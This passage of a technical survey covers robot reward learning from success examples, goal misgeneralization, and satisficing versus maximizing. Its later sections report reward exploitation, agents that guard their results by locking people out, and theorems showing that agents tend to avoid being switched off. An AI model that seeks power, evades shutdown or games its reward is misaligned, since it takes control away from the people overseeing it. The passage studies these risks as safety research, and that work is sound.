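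RCE did better than VICE, PURL, ORIL and several other methods on every task. Only RCE made any progress on hammering or moving the object into the bin. The strongest competitor, SQIL, made progress on the two easiest tasks.

Some tasks needed far fewer examples. Performance was about the same with 100 examples for a reaching task, 20 for pushing and one for the drawer. A door or drawer can be open in only a few ways, so one example may be enough to define the goal.

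Three more tasks used camera images. In two, the arm had to reach an object whose position or size changed between attempts. The robot couldn't change the object's size, so it couldn't recreate any marked image exactly. RCE still learned to reach objects whose sizes weren't in the examples. The other methods made some progress on both tasks but learned more slowly.

In the third task, the arm had to clear an object off the table, and only RCE made progress. The researchers made the success images by deleting the object from the scene, and they counted an attempt as successful if the object ended up out of sight, so pushing it off the far edge of the table and out of view would count. No method, including RCE, learned image-based versions of the harder tasks.

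RCE failed when Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with random states from complete expert demonstrations. In many of those states, the task is still unfinished. SQIL also did worse with these states, even though it was designed to learn from demonstrations.

The researchers also found that RCE's scores were poorly calibrated, even when the policy worked well. On the bin task, the predictions were so low that the researchers changed the algorithm to use the higher of its two classifiers' predictions instead of the lower one. Odds of 0.81 therefore don't mean that the robot has an 81% chance of success. The missing α would distort the number even if the classifier were otherwise perfect.

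### A simpler method with constant rewards

Soft Q imitation learning, or *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), needs no classifier. It gives every transition in an expert's demonstrations a reward of 1 and every transition from the agent's own experience a reward of 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on batches drawn half from the demonstrations and half from the agent's experience.

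Researchers can use SQIL with success examples by treating each marked state as one that leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, a tidy table then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In the chain from A to G, the values are 8.1, 9 and 10, which are ten times RCE's odds.

These values leave out the zeros that SQIL assigns when the robot reaches G by itself. As the robot improves, more of its successes enter the data with a reward of 0, so the average reward for succeeding falls. Reddy and colleagues note that balancing the batches keeps the reward for behaving like the expert at 1/2 or more under the default setting. The reward for one outcome can still fall below 1/2. If 60% of the marked examples and all of the robot's recent experience show the same layout, the average reward for that layout is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38.

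Reddy and colleagues found that the decline did no harm if they stopped training once the learning error reached its minimum. In image-based games and simulated movement tasks, SQIL outperformed direct copying of the expert and was competitive with GAIL.

### When unfinished work looks better than finished work

In SQIL, no state should be worth more than one where the task is already done. But the algorithm calculates each stored state's value partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the marked examples are worth 10, and the network wrongly gives an unfamiliar state a value of 13. The state before it then gets a target of 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, which is still more than 10, so the robot heads there instead of finishing the table. This error comes from the value estimates, since SQIL has no reward model.

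Ablett, Chan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*. Their method, VPACE, adds a penalty to the learning error for every stored state:

λ · [max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)²].

Q is the estimated value, Q_max is the average value of the marked examples, and Q_min is the lowest value that the rewards allow. If Q is 12, Q_max is 10 and λ is 10, the penalty is 10 × 2² = 40. Estimates between Q_min and Q_max are not penalized. RCE doesn't need this penalty, because the target score for a stored state, γw/(1 + γw), is always below the 1 assigned to a marked example.

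VPACE also helps the robot explore. The person supplies success examples for simple auxiliary tasks, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, and the robot learns a separate policy for each. During practice, a scheduler switches among these policies and the one for the main task, and every policy learns from all the data. After training, the robot uses only the main policy.

Ablett and colleagues found that the exploration made the overestimates worse. Without the penalty, robots learned to grasp two blocks at once or to nearly insert the wrong block, because the network assigned higher values to those states than to the finished task. Performance on the block tasks fell as training continued. The penalty prevented this decline but made no difference on many of the simpler tasks.

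The researchers tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks and two on a real robot. Each main or auxiliary task used 200 examples in simulation and 50 on the real robot. Including auxiliary tasks, most of the block tasks therefore took 1,000 examples, with some examples shared between tasks, and each real task took 150. People collected all the examples for the real tasks in less than a minute.

VPACE's advantage was largest on the hardest simulated tasks, such as inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimeter to spare. On the real arm, it learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. These tasks were fairly simple, since the arm moved only along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door. The robot also got positions from a printed marker, so it did not have to interpret the whole image.

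With only ten examples per task, VPACE did much worse at inserting a block, but at unstacking and restacking two blocks it still did far better than any other method did with 200. When the agent received the true success signal instead of examples, it failed at both tasks, even with the same auxiliary tasks and a value limit. Adding states from expert demonstrations lowered peak performance, probably because the agent earned as much for lingering halfway as for finishing.

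A robot that learns from success examples can use any method that produces the desired outcome. In two tasks with a simulated hand, VPACE earned high scores by hitting a door handle without grasping it and by throwing a hammer. Ablett and colleagues wrote that such movements would almost certainly damage a real environment. When they limited the hand to small movements from its current position, VPACE learned more careful behavior.

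All the tests used marked examples that resembled one another. The penalty might work less well with two different table layouts. If the correct values were 8 for one layout and 10 for the other, the average would be 9, and VPACE would penalize the correct estimate of 10 for the better layout.

### Why two papers disagree about SQIL and RCE

Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE was much better than SQIL. Ablett and colleagues found the reverse in almost all their tests, even without the penalty or the auxiliary tasks.

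They traced much of the difference to the earlier paper's implementation of SQIL, which used a classification loss instead of the original squared error. It also lacked *n*-step returns, which estimate a state's value partly from what happens several steps later. Eysenbach and colleagues had used ten-step returns in RCE and reported that this substantially improved performance on two of three tasks.

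Ablett and colleagues reran the earlier paper's code on its arm and hand tasks, this time giving SQIL *n*-step returns as well. RCE and SQIL with the classification loss then performed almost identically. SQIL with squared error did better than both on average, but that version ran in Ablett and colleagues' own code, which differed in other ways, such as giving the robot's experience a reward of −1 instead of 0 and adding small random variations to the success examples.

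The comparison within the same code is more informative. It suggests that *n*-step returns accounted for most of RCE's original advantage, and that its special weights and targets added little on these tasks. The other result shows that a well-tuned SQIL can beat RCE, but not why. RCE's derivation is still useful for understanding what such methods optimize, since SQIL also depends on how often each outcome appears among the examples and in the robot's experience.

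### Learning without further practice

RCE, SQIL and VPACE normally collect new experience as they learn. Hatch and colleagues wanted a policy from a fixed collection of past attempts. Their method, LAEO, first ignores the success examples and learns from the stored attempts which states tend to follow which actions. It trains a network f(s, a, g) to tell states g that really came later in the same attempt from states drawn at random. The value of an action is then proportional to

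the average of exp(f(s, a, g)) over all marked examples g.

If training is perfect, exp(f) is the discounted chance of reaching g, divided by how common g is in the data. For the chain in which A, B and G are equally common, this gives 0.81/(1/3) = 2.43 at A, 2.7 at B and 3 at G. RCE gives the same numbers without α.

LAEO trains its network on the large collection and uses the few marked examples only to calculate an average. A reward model must be trained on the few examples before it is applied to the large collection, so it has more opportunity to memorize them. LAEO outperformed methods with learned rewards on four tasks that supplied exact positions and two that supplied images.

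However, LAEO's values describe what would happen if the robot kept behaving as it did in the stored attempts. If the robot had rarely placed the fork correctly, LAEO would undervalue picking it up, even if the robot could now learn to place it. LAEO improves on the old behavior once and does not recalculate the values for the improved policy, so it may not find the best policy.

### Adding observed failures

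Two methods from 2026 still predict later success but also record whether each attempt succeeded, so the robot no longer has to estimate how often each state led to success.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* uses a recursion much like RCE's. The target at the last step of an attempt is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is the model's own prediction for the next step. The recursion has no discount, so all three states in the chain from A to G would score 1.

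The researchers subtract 1 from the prediction before using it as a reward. Otherwise, a robot with a steady 90% chance of success would earn 9 points over ten steps and 90 over a hundred, which would encourage it to work slowly. After the subtraction, it loses 1 point over ten steps and 10 over a hundred.

They compared several rewards on simulated tasks, giving each policy 6,400 practice attempts. On the longest tasks, the new reward raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. A simple success-or-failure reward lowered it by 1.4 points, and Robometer, the reward model that favored the wrong drawer in an earlier experiment, lowered it by 13.8.

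Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compared successful and failed attempts directly. Their reward adds two parts:

reward = outcome + λ · log(share among successes / share among failures).

The shares measure how common the current state and action are at that step of past attempts. If they appear in 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1. The researchers limit its size so that one unusual step can't dominate. They proved that, if actions always have the same effect and the shares are exact counts, any policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the true success rate. When outcomes depend partly on luck, an action that succeeded once by chance could look better than it is.

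On a real robot arm, a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The robot put toy corn in a pot, opened a drawer and covered a knife with a cloth, each with a success rate of over 80%. With the success signal alone, it failed to improve at the first two tasks. It started from a policy trained on more than 60,000 recordings, so these results can't be compared with results from methods that start from success examples alone.

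Tsao and colleagues also measured how much the confirmed failures helped. In one simulated task, they mixed successful attempts into the set of failures, making it more like an unlabeled pool. The more successes they added, the more slowly the robot learned.

Outcome labels did not always help. On two simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations, the new method did no better than GAIL, which treats all the robot's attempts as bad. Tsao and colleagues think this is because the robot started with no successes, so both methods initially learned from nearly the same good and bad examples.

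## When all the good examples share the wrong feature

A robot that gets a high score by sweeping the dishes off the table has found a state that the classifier scores wrongly. A classifier can also learn a coherent concept other than the one people had in mind, as in the earlier lamp example. Suppose all ten tidy tables in the marked photographs have a blue cloth on them. "Tidy" and "blue cloth" then fit the marks equally well, and a robot rewarded for the second will reliably spread a blue cloth over the dirty dishes. The result does share a feature with every marked photograph.

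### What the unlabeled pool rules out

The pool shows how common each feature is among frames that nobody selected. Suppose the cloth appears in 60% of the pool. Both rules accept every marked photograph and α is 0.2, so by the earlier formula, the untidy frames that the cloth rule wrongly accepts make up 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 of the pool. Untidy frames make up 0.8 of the pool in total, so the rule's implied false-positive rate is 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%. The tidiness rule accepts 20% of the pool, so its implied rate is zero. PU training therefore favors tidiness, even though nobody has labeled any untidy tables.

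If the cloth appears in only 20% of the pool, the two rules tie. The table compares the implied rates with the true ones, assuming the cloth is equally common on tidy and untidy tables.

| Rule | Frames accepted out of 1,000 | Implied false-positive rate | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Blue cloth, in 60% of the pool | 600 | 50% | 60% |
| Blue cloth, in 20% of the pool | 200 | 0% | 20% |
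| Blue cloth, in 5% of the pool | 50 | −19% | 5% |

The implied rates are too low because the formula assumes SCAR. The cloth rule accepts every marked frame, so the formula counts all 200 tidy frames as accepted. In the third row, only 40 of them have a cloth. The rule therefore rejects 160 tidy frames and accepts 160 untidy ones, which is worse than rejecting everything. If 20% of tidy frames had a cloth, ten randomly marked ones would all have it only about once in ten million tries.

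PU learning thus screens out false cues that are common in the pool, but not cues that are about as rare as success. If a cue is rarer than success, the implied rate becomes negative, and training without the floor would prefer the cloth rule to the tidiness rule. With the floor, training pushes the classifier to accept more of the pool, as in PURL's test with differently shaped blocks, but the formula doesn't determine which extra frames it accepts.

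When two rules fit the examples equally well, the network tends to learn whichever is easier. That can turn out well, as when RCE reached objects of sizes its examples didn't include. But a large patch of blue is probably easier to recognize than well-aligned cutlery, so the network would probably learn the color instead.

A cue can easily be as rare as success, because the same occasion often produces both. Suppose the household puts out the blue cloth when it tidies up for guests, so the cloth appears on 180 of the 200 tidy tables and on 20 untidy ones. The cloth rule then classifies 96% of the pool correctly, but it fails once a robot can lay the cloth without tidying.

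If the pool is the robot's own experience, the mistake can eventually correct itself, much as in VICE, because the robot keeps covering messy tables and the cloth becomes common in the pool. This correction never happens if the pool is a fixed collection of past attempts.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. Its best-known test used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

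Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. It was harder to fix in a maze, where they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They then tried placing the cheese anywhere within a larger region around that corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

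In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered.

The policy and the value function can also learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the value function was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and highest just in front of the final wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. So an engineer who has checked a success classifier still has to check what the policy learned from it.

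*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in other kinds of systems, including one that learned from ten examples. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model's part was to ask for their values and then give the answer. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" In all ten examples a question had come before the answer, and Gopher still asked one even though its instructions said to answer once every value was known.

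Shah and colleagues distinguish such cases from plain incompetence, which can do less damage. One agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skillfully and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice.

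### Which feature wins, and how to change it

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an agent's training history affects which feature it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Twelve learned only one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after their first. They then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings, some with colors and shapes that no agent had trained on.

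The agents chose consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than color, unlike in the test with the yellow gem, so neither preference is universal. The agents also kept their first-stage goals through the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new one. If success classifiers behave similarly, they will learn less from photographs that show a new aspect of tidiness when those photographs still include the blue cloth.

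Mixing in a few varied situations, as with the 2% of random coins, doesn't always work. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved why. A level is decisive if the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior there. If returns range from 0 to 1, failing on every decisive level lowers an agent's average return by at most the fraction of levels that are decisive. So if 1% of levels are decisive and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the agent can still have the wrong goal. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be decisive to avoid this in two of their three simulated environments, and about 1% in the third.

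In their remedy, an adversary keeps picking levels with high regret for the agent to train on. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. A mouse that runs to the corner of a maze has no regret if the cheese is there and high regret if it is elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere soon dominate its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels.

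In the experiments, the strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 was decisive. It calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible outside a simulation. When the method instead estimated that return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment.

### When there is no reward to consult

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that all these remedies need a reward that remains correct in the decisive situations. When the researchers move the coin, the game still rewards reaching it. A robot trained on ten photographs has no such reward. If its classifier has learned to detect a blue cloth, a messy table covered with one gets the maximum reward and has no regret, so the adversary will not select it. Adding tables without cloths makes the pool more varied, but somebody still has to judge them.

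The robot's failure would also be harder to detect from its score. The learned classifier is wrong, so it gives the robot a high score for pursuing the cloth. An agent that runs past the coin earns little of the reward it trained on, which lets its designers detect the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have a badly specified goal and also generalize it wrongly. For example, a robot rewarded for blue cloths might learn to go to the drawer where the household keeps them, and keep going there after someone has moved the cloths.

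One well-chosen photograph can correct the classifier. Suppose the person marks an eleventh photograph, of a tidy table without a cloth. The cloth appears in 20% of the pool, independently of tidiness. The table below gives the estimated error of four rules under the formula with the floor.

| Rule | Accepts the new photograph | Share of pool accepted | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Yes | 20% | 0% |
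| Blue cloth | No | 20% | 3.6% |
| Tidy and blue cloth | No | 4% | 1.8% |
| Tidy or blue cloth | Yes | 36% | 16% |

The new photograph counts against the two rules that require a cloth, and the pool counts against the rule that accepts too much. Tidiness leads by only 1.8 percentage points because the new photograph is one of eleven, and a network might treat that photograph as an exception. The person also has to realize that the cloth is the problem.

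### Finding the rival concepts first

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that looks for such ambiguities before anyone answers a question. It trains one network with several heads, each a separate classifier. The heads must all fit the labeled examples but make statistically independent predictions on an unlabeled pool, so knowing one head's prediction should give no information about another's.

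Independence works better than requiring the heads to disagree on everything, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another uses the same feature in reverse. In the example above, the tidiness and cloth rules accept the same frame 4% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance (0.2 × 0.2). The rules are therefore independent, and they disagree about 320 of the 1,000 frames. DivDis selects the frames with the largest disagreement, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. The queries about high-scoring states described earlier would find the mistake only after the robot had started to act on it.

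Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabeled pool also included the other two combinations. DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels, reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination it handled worst. An ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8% on its worst combination, because both networks tended to learn the easier feature. In a simpler test that paired digits with pictures of cars and trucks, one label was enough to choose the better head.

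These experiments used labeled examples of both classes. A programmer with only marked photographs would have to train each head with a PU formula. DivDis has an optional term that keeps the share of positive predictions near a chosen value, and α would be the natural value to choose.

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), a later method for reward models, keeps all the heads and gives more weight to those that best fit a few new labels. This suits cases where people want different things.

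### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, calls a related approach concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he describes photographs of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI trained on these images might later learn to change the text. When the word no longer matches the expression, the AI should produce one candidate goal based on the expression and another based on the word, instead of silently choosing one.

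Unlabeled data help show which candidate features are worth considering. Armstrong gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit could also serve as the rule. If the unlabeled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful distinction is between left and right.

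Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward, and ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

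A more cautious version skipped the question and maximized the average of the two rewards. It got the coin 65.42% of the time. A table-setting robot that did the same would tidy the table and lay a blue cloth on it, which satisfies both rules. The approach works less well when the candidate rewards conflict. As an example, Filan suggested a goal that favors a high bank balance until some date and a low one afterward. Armstrong agreed that averaging can't reconcile opposites, and said an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in people's behavior suggests them.

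### If the right concept is not among the candidates

A person's answer can only select from the concepts that the first stage found. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) consider that stage the critical one for this reason. Lee and colleagues' results show how a concept can go missing. They combined four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training, into one image. With four heads, the best head for the easiest picture was 99.4% accurate, but the best head for the hardest, a photograph of an object, was only 53.4% accurate. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier trained on the right feature reached 68.7%.

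Adding classifier heads doesn't reliably help. Benoit and colleagues tried two to five heads on the bird photographs, using the second-best network for each method, and found no meaningful improvement. They also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For a pool of 1,000 frames, there can be 1,999 rules that all fit the training data and do no better than guessing, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the frames.

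Performance also depends on how the false cue relates to the truth in the unlabeled pool. DivDis did best when the two were unrelated. D-BAT, a similar method that trains each new classifier to contradict the earlier ones, did best when the cue was always wrong. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the cloth appears on all the tidy tables in the pool and no others, no method that relies on disagreement can separate the two rules.

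A single deciding label can also hide the fact that no head has learned the right concept. When two heads disagree about whether a table is tidy, one of them has to be right, so one label always favors one head, even if one has learned "blue cloth" and the other "lamp on". Labeling more of the disputed frames provides a check, because a head that is right only half the time on them would pass 16 independent tests about once in 65,000 tries. If the best head keeps making mistakes, the programmer should look for another concept instead of accepting that head.

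Methods with an explicit list of candidates have the same limitation. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that learns rules about how events unfold over time by asking about cases where its current rule and a rival disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, but never the right rule, as long as that rule is on the list and the answers are correct.

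*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a list of features instead. The robot uses a person's demonstrations to infer which features they controlled carefully and which they neglected. It then asks them to compare movements that differ in the neglected features, and explains what to pay attention to. In simulations that began with ten demonstrations, the better starting assumptions improved results by up to 30.8% over standard preference queries when the robot could ask only a few questions. A language model decides which features are irrelevant to the task, and the robot initially gives them little weight. The model would probably treat the color of a tablecloth as irrelevant, which saves a question in most homes but is a mistake in one where the family wants the blue cloth.

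## Whether the agent stops at good enough

Suppose the robot has learned to recognize every tidy table. It still might not lay one and then leave it alone, even though its user called ten tables good and never called one better than another. The user's photographs show only outcomes, and the robot also has to choose among plans for reaching them.

### A goal, a score and a search

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in papers from 1955 and 1956. Simon's satisficer sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level can fall after repeated failures and rise after easy successes.

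Satisficing is a rule about when to stop searching. It differs from having a goal with many acceptable outcomes, such as any of the 200 tidy layouts, or a score that stops rising, such as one that gives 1 to every tidy table, however tidy. A robot with such a goal and score can still search without limit for the plan most likely to succeed.

| Plan | Chance that the table is tidy at dinner |
|---|---|
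| Lay the table | 98% |
| Lay it and check it again before dinner | 99.5% |
| Lay it and lock the dining room | 99.9% |

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a plan's average score is its probability of success. A maximizer therefore still keeps everyone out of the dining room unless its score includes the side effects. A small penalty would be enough here, since the lock raises the probability of success by only 0.4 percentage points over the second plan. But somebody has to think of the penalty, and the next-best plan may have a different side effect.

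A satisficer with an aspiration level of 95% would take the first plan if it considered the plans in this order, but it would lock the dining room if it considered them in reverse.

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives another example, an agent whose goal is to have about ten paperclips. If its score is capped, it won't cover the world in paperclips, but it may count the ones it has over and over, because each count makes it a little more certain of the number. The cap on values in VPACE has the same limitation. It keeps the estimated value of an unfinished table from exceeding that of a finished one, but the robot still maximizes estimated value.

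A robot that learns by trial and error may never discover such a small advantage. It would need about 450 attempts with each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 99.9%. A robot with an accurate model of the household could calculate the difference without trying either plan.

### Success once or success throughout

What the robot does after laying the table depends on when success counts. Fu and colleagues defined several objectives for VICE, which retrains its classifier as the robot practices. ANY asks for success on at least one step, and ALL asks for success on every step. If p is the classifier's success probability for the current step, then

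ANY: chance now = p + (1 − p) · average chance from the next step on

ALL: chance now = p · average chance from the next step on.

VICE uses the logarithms of these chances. Under ALL, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the usual reward of log p at each step. A third objective, AT, counts success only at one chosen time, such as dinnertime.

The table compares two ways of spending three steps.

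| Behavior | Score at each step | ANY | ALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through the goal | 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.01% |
| Stay near the goal | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 93.6% | 21.6% |

Fu and colleagues tested both objectives on a simulated arm that had to throw a block to a target, using success probabilities they set by hand. Under ANY, the arm tended to throw the block through the target. Under ALL, it made a short toss that kept the block nearby. The block's average distance from the target was almost the same, 0.61 and 0.59, but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. That gap is weak evidence of a difference, because the closest approach varied by about 0.2 across the five runs.

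The ANY formula also treats each step as a new chance of success. If the robot stays near the goal for ten steps instead of passing through in three, its chance of success rises to 99.99%. This makes sense if success is a new event at each step, but not if the classifier is unsure whether the knife under the napkin is clean, because waiting doesn't change whether the knife is clean.

A policy derived from ANY keeps trying to succeed again after the robot has already succeeded. Fu and colleagues describe a correction that tracks the probability that success has already happened and makes the agent indifferent to its later actions once that probability reaches 1. With this correction, the robot would have no reason to guard the table, but it would also be indifferent to clearing it before anyone sat down.

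RCE's objective is closer to ALL in this respect, because it is the chance that the table is tidy when the run ends, and the run can end at any step. With γ = 0.99, the objective is 0.90 if the table becomes tidy after 10 steps and stays tidy, and 0.82 if that takes 20 steps. If the table is tidy only at step 10, the objective is 0.009. The agent therefore scores higher by tidying the table sooner and by keeping it tidy.

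It can also favor protecting the result. Suppose that at each step after the robot finishes, there is a 1% chance that someone permanently disturbs the table. The value of a finished table is then 0.50 instead of 1. The robot could spend up to 68 extra steps locking the dining room first and still get a higher value than if it left the room unlocked. With γ = 0.9, even one extra step would lose more value than it gained. An engineer who raises γ so that the robot can learn longer tasks also gives it more reason to keep people away.

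### Why a satisficer might choose to maximize

Armstrong argued that a satisficer could turn itself into a maximizer, so a rule that stops the search at 95% may not avoid this. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. A maximizer of the same utility does at least as well on average, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. If working out a plan is hard for the satisficer but rewriting its own program is easy, the simplest way to reach the target may be to become a maximizer, which would then find the plan.

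A reader of the post gave an example in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an average of 9 paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can get 10 by refusing. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 and average only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself before the toss as a maximizer, which would refuse the offer and average 9.

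The robot could face the same choice with a target of 95%. Suppose that on half of all days the kitchen is so busy that even its best plan succeeds only 90% of the time. On the other days it can choose between a quick plan that succeeds 95% of the time and a slow one that always succeeds. Choosing the quick plan on those days gives an average success rate of 92.5%, while choosing the slow one gives exactly 95%.

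Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target gains nothing by changing. Armstrong agreed that it would be indifferent, but an indifferent agent might still change. One reader suggested capping the utility, so that Sally would value 9 and 10 paperclips equally and have no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximizer. The cap wouldn't help the robot, because its score for a tidy table is already capped at 1 and it still gains by making a tidy table more likely.

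If Sally could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the first prize without rewriting herself, but she would then act exactly like a maximizer. Armstrong also considered requiring that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the target. The agent could satisfy that rule by blinding itself, since its estimate can't fall without new information. A robot with such a rule might cover its camera as soon as the table looked tidy.

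These arguments show that a satisficer could maximize, but not that it usually will. A robot arm that can only choose its next movement, for example, cannot rewrite itself. The danger grows with the range of plans available to the agent, which may include building a separate maximizer that keeps working after the satisficer has reached its target.

### Keeping options open

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study a satisficer that picks at random among the options that reach its threshold. They use a simplified scene from Pac-Man, in which going left leads to death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3.

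There are six possible orders. In two of them death is worth 0, so the satisficer always goes right. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, so it goes right half the time. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time. A maximizer also survives in four of the six cases, so satisficing doesn't make the agent any more likely to die.

The general theorem applies when one choice keeps at least *n* times as many outcomes open as another, in the sense that relabeling the outcomes can turn the smaller set into *n* different parts of the larger one. The relabeling must leave the full set of options unchanged. Then, for any set of utilities, at least *n* times as many ways of assigning them to outcomes make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli call this a tendency to seek power, because an agent with power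 can reach many different outcomes.

For example, suppose the robot can bring about any one of ten outcomes, and one of them requires letting someone switch it off. If two of the ten are acceptable, there are 45 possible pairs of acceptable outcomes. A satisficer never lets itself be switched off in 36 of them, and does so half of the time in the other 9.

An agent that picked among all ten outcomes at random would also stay on 90% of the time. The theorem covers random choice too, so its conclusion follows from counting options and doesn't require the agent to want to survive. It also weights every reassignment of the utilities equally, while people choose goals deliberately. The result applies only to agents that can reach the larger set of outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli present its extension to advanced real-world systems as speculation. Still, it shows that accepting any outcome above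 a threshold does not by itself make an agent accept being switched off.

### Aiming for a range

In another design, the user sets an acceptable range instead of a minimum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose user specifies which average totals are acceptable for several measurements at once. For example, the user might ask for ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each. The measurements can also be probabilities of events, so a household could ask for at least a 95% chance of a tidy table, at most a 1% chance of a broken plate and at most a 1% chance of locking anyone out.

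The agent first uses its model of the environment to work out which totals it can achieve. To keep this manageable, it calculates the results of a few reference policies, one more than the number of measurements, and considers mixtures of them. At each step it then does the following:

1. It picks one action freely, by any rule the designer likes.
2. It picks other actions that would shift the expected totals in different directions.
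3. It chooses at random among these actions, with probabilities that keep the average within the acceptable range and make the free choice as likely as possible.
4. It sees what happens and sets a new range for the remaining steps.

Suppose the agent's only instruction is to succeed between 95% and 98% of the time. If it would otherwise lock the dining room, which succeeds 99.9% of the time, it must sometimes use a less successful plan instead. If that plan is a careless one that succeeds 90% of the time, the agent can still lock the dining room in up to 81% of cases. The agent has no incentive to reach 99.9%, but the range alone doesn't rule out locking the room, whereas the separate limit on locking people out does.

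Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will keep its averages within the range if that is possible and suitable reference policies are available. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model with finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and never returns to a state it has left. Because the result covers only averages, an agent asked for ten pieces of fruit could buy twenty half of the time and none otherwise. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable.

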